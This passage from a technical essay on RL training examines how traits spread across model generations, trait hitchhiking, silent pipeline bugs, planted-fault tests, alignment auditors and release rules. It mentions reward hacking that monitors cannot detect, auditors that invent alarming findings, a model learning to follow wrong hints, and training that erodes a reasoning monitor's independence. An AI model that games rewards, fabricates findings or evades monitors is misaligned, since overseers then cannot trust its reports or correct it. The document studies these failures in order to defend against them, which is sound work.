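| Start | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 52% |

Comparing each model only with its predecessor could miss the early growth, because 1,000 answers from the older model would contain about one example and 1,000 from the newer model about two. Comparing every model with one fixed older model would make the trend easier to see.

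The calculation assumes that every generation reaches the best possible policy, that the next model inherits the trait in full, and that the extra reward stays the same. Stopping training early would slow the growth, and a filter that removed half of the examples with the trait would almost cancel it. If every generation instead started from the original model and used it as the reference, the trait would stay at 0.2%. The formula applies to each prompt separately, so the average grows more slowly once the trait is common on some prompts.

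Without a KL penalty, this formula gives no limit, and growth depends on how long training runs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict growth within a run. Its prediction uses how common a behaviour is after SFT and how far its rewards exceed those of the alternatives. For the reward $R$ itself, the equation is

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \kappa\eta\,\sigma_R,$$

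where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of rewards within a group and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant for the training recipe. After fitting that constant on one run, the team predicted the gains in each part of the reward across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains. This supports the idea that simple selection equations can describe RL, but it doesn't test whether a trait compounds from one model to the next.

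### Measuring which traits training selects

In Redwood Research's qualitative account of selection, training favours a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that gets it selected, and the model's initial tendencies also affect the outcome. In the odds calculation, $e^{d/\beta}$ represents the selection and the starting odds represent the initial tendency.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) aims to quantify such arguments. Apollo evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, and its co-authors come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The researchers introduce *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common, and report verifying it in experiments across RL pipelines and models. They aim to find which pressure makes a misaligned trait more common,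 so that developers can address the cause.

A separate paper from the University of Cambridge takes a formula for the same question from evolutionary biology. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give each answer a trait score $s$, such as 1 if it is sycophantic and 0 if it isn't. They write $\omega$ for the factor by which an update changes that answer's probability. The average trait score $T$ then changes by

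$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s].$$

This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. The covariance is positive when the update favours answers with the trait. The other term covers changes in the trait score of the same answer, so it is zero for any trait that depends only on the text.

Suppose 10% of answers have a trait, and an update multiplies their probability by 1.18 and that of all other answers by 0.98. The covariance between the trait and the multiplier is $0.1 \times 1.18 - 0.1 = 0.018$, so the trait rises to 11.8%. This can happen even if the trait is not part of the reward criteria, as long as answers with the trait tend to get higher rewards for some other reason. Soubki and colleagues call this *hitchhiking*.

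The formula can also separate the effects of several rewards in an idealised case. If an update raised each answer's probability in proportion to its advantage, and the advantage were a sum of one part per reward, the covariance would split in the same way. Developers could then see which reward was spreading the trait. The split is only approximate in practice, because real updates also change the probability of answers that the policy never sampled.

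Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic questions with four options and a hint from another person. The reward depended only on the correct answer. When hints were right at least half the time during training, the model learned to follow almost every wrong hint in a later test. It didn't learn to do this when hints were right 10% or 25% of the time. With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, so following it brought no more reward than guessing. The formula's estimate of the total change in hint-following was within 0.033 of the measured change, averaged over three runs in each condition.

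They also tracked 15 features of a larger Qwen model's internal activations while training it on school maths problems. Features that accompanied right answers at the start generally became stronger, and those that accompanied wrong answers generally became weaker. The estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98.

This close agreement is partly built in, because the Price equation is true by definition. The experiments show that a sample of answers can be large enough to estimate its terms, but a trait in 0.1% of answers would appear only about once in a sample of 1,000. The equation needs the model's probabilities after the update, so it can explain a past change but not forecast the next one. Internal features are also hard to track, because training can change how a model represents them. The team avoided this problem by freezing the layers up to the one it measured, which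 may be impractical in a real training run.

### Why tests of single parts miss faults

Measuring a trait shows that something in training favours it, but the cause may be a software fault, and most of the software lies outside the model. *torchtest2* (2026) describes a tool that checks a model before training. Of 18 silent training errors in a public collection, the tool could not detect 15, including data lost between chips, bugs in distributed training and a faulty training loop. In another collection, it could not detect six of nine silent bugs.

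Software that serves language models has similar problems. *Ekka* (2026) analysed 70 reports of silent errors in such software. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was plausible text with a lower benchmark score. Someone reading a few answers could easily miss the error, so developers need to know what score to expect.

### Small runs with a known correct outcome

Silent bugs have no universal test of correctness, because the right output depends on the context, as *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) points out. A small training run can supply such a test if developers know in advance how it should end:

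| Run | Correct outcome | What another outcome suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a colour and reward "teal" | "Teal" becomes common | A flipped sign, or rewards attached to the wrong answers |
| Give every answer the same reward, with no KL penalty | Answers stay the same | An unintended penalty or a wrong advantage |
| Use a perfect checker on problems the model sometimes solves | Accuracy approaches 100% | A fault in the update, such as mismatched software |

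Qi's team used a version of the last run to compare number formats. Random-reward controls belong to the same family.

These runs can be small. The hint experiment used 100 updates with 128 answers each, on a model with half a billion parameters. But both SFT bugs described above appeared only in distributed training, so a test on a single chip would have missed them. Some faults also take time to appear, as the VeXact comparison showed. Developers therefore need short runs on the production set-up and occasional longer ones.

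A known result can expose a fault in evaluation too. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes how a team measured its old model again on the same day as a new one. The old model's rate, previously 24%, came out at 1.1%. The team rescored the old stored answers and got 24.1%, which showed that the scoring program still worked. The fault was in the program that generated the answers, which turned off the model's reasoning by default and had run for four hours on four GPUs without any warning.

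### Planting faults to test the alarms

Known-outcome runs test the pipeline. To test the alarms, developers can plant a fault on purpose in a copy of the pipeline and see which alarms respond:

| Planted fault | Alarm that should respond | Alarm that may stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the last line of long prompts | Comparison of stored and trained text | Training loss |
| Delete the tests for even-length lists | Wrong code submitted to the grader | Average reward |
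| Leave old weights on one generating machine | Weight checksums | Average difference in probabilities |
| Show reasoning to one grader | Search for a random string in its input | Scores from the grader |

Planted faults can also calibrate an alarm. Von Csefalvay advises investigating if average answer length changes by more than 30% during RL, but gives no detection rate for that threshold. Adding length biases of several sizes to the reward would show how large a bias must be to trigger the alarm.

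*TTrace* (2025) describes an error checker for distributed training and reports the closest published test on training software. The team reproduced 11 silent bugs from the history of two Nvidia libraries, and the checker found all of them. It also found three new bugs in the latest versions, which Nvidia confirmed. Finding all 11 is encouraging, but a checker that misses 20% of such bugs would still do so about 9% of the time. The 11 were also bugs that someone had already found by other means.

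Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, planted hidden behaviours in models' system prompts and trained another model to investigate them. Their first two rewards failed because the auditor learned to invent alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. They then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and included models with no planted behaviour to keep false alarms low. The trained auditor, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6. People who look for planted faults could also learn to report faults that aren't there, so some of their exercises should contain none.

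Engineers who verify computer chips and self-driving vehicles list the factors that can vary, generate random tests across their combinations, and record which combinations they have tested. This record reveals gaps in testing that a low failure count would hide. For a training pipeline, five sources of labels, four ranges of answer length, three graders and three kinds of chip give 180 combinations, but about 20 well-chosen tests can include every pair of values from different factors.

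Testing pairs suits faults like Anthropic's misrouted requests, which became much more common only after a change to load balancing. The map can't reveal a fault that depends on something nobody listed. None of the companies whose incidents are described earlier has published such a map for its training pipeline, so there is little public evidence of how well the method works there.

### Replaying one batch from label to update

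To replay a batch, developers store the output of every step: the raw labels, the tokens and loss mask, the rollouts, the exact text each grader received, the rewards, the advantages and the gradient. They can later rerun each step on its stored input and investigate the first step whose output has changed. They should also rerun the whole sequence from the raw labels, because a change may matter only when two steps run together.

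Storing the text takes little space. A batch of 8,192 rollouts with 10,000 tokens each contains about 82 million tokens, which take up about 0.66 gigabytes at 4 bytes for each token's identity and 4 for its probability. The gradient of a model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, so developers may prefer to store a summary of it for each layer.

Replay detects changes, so it misses a fault that was present from the start. People therefore need to check at least one batch by hand, and the loss mask is a good place to start. *What Broke & Why* explains that if the chat template lacks certain markers, some software produces a mask with no tokens selected. Training then continues with no tokens to learn from, and the loss curve can still look plausible. A single line of code that stops the run when the mask is empty would catch this fault.

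Running the same batch through two independent implementations can also reveal an old fault. The researchers who reported the DeepSpeed bug confirmed their fix this way, using one version that kept the optimiser on the GPU and another from a different library. But if the implementations share a mistake, as the five PPO implementations with the length bias did, the comparison won't reveal it.

### Recording where each reward came from

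Each reward needs a record of the original label or test, the grader's version, the environment, the chat template, the model weights and the machine. Developers who find a fault can then list the rewards it affected. Without such records, they may have to discard a whole dataset or guess which rewards were affected.

Version records also speed up the search for a cause. If a result worsened within 1,000 changes to the code, testing the middle version and repeating this on the half that contains the fault finds the change in about 10 runs. The DeepSpeed bug, for example, came from an identifiable change in September 2024. The search works less well when two changes do harm only in combination, or when a result varies so much by chance that each version needs several runs.

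The software should write these records from the settings it actually used. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the filename indicated that the model had used its reasoning, but the setting had turned reasoning off. The team discarded every mislabelled file and made the setting a fixed part of the measurement's definition. Jürß and Liò's experiment on hidden topics, described earlier, is direct evidence that such records make audits more accurate, though its datasets were much simpler than a company's full pipeline.

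### Requiring independent measures to agree

A release rule can require a model to pass several tests. If two tests each miss 20% of bad models and their errors are independent, only 4% of bad models pass both. Now suppose each test still misses 20%, but 10% of bad models have a fault that neither test can detect, and the remaining misses are independent. About 11% of bad models then pass both tests, and adding more tests that can't detect that fault can never bring this below 10%.

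Stricter rules also delay good models. If each of two tests independently fails 10% of good models by mistake, requiring both to pass stops 19% of them. Treating a failed test as a reason to investigate reduces these delays, provided the people who want to release the model can't simply dismiss the result. No one has published a comparison of how many bad releases such rules prevent or how long they delay good ones.

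Two measures with different names can share a source of error. For GPT-4o, the reward based on thumbs ratings and the A/B test both depended on what users liked. A measure can also lose its independence if training penalises whatever it flags, as happened with OpenAI's reasoning monitor. The penalty that Soubki and colleagues suggest for unwanted traits carries the same risk.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, tried confining what the model learned from flagged cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they removed after training. This prevented cheating in their experiments, including kinds the monitors couldn't detect, but they tested only small models and simple monitors. At least one release measure should come from data and graders not used in training, whatever training method developers choose.
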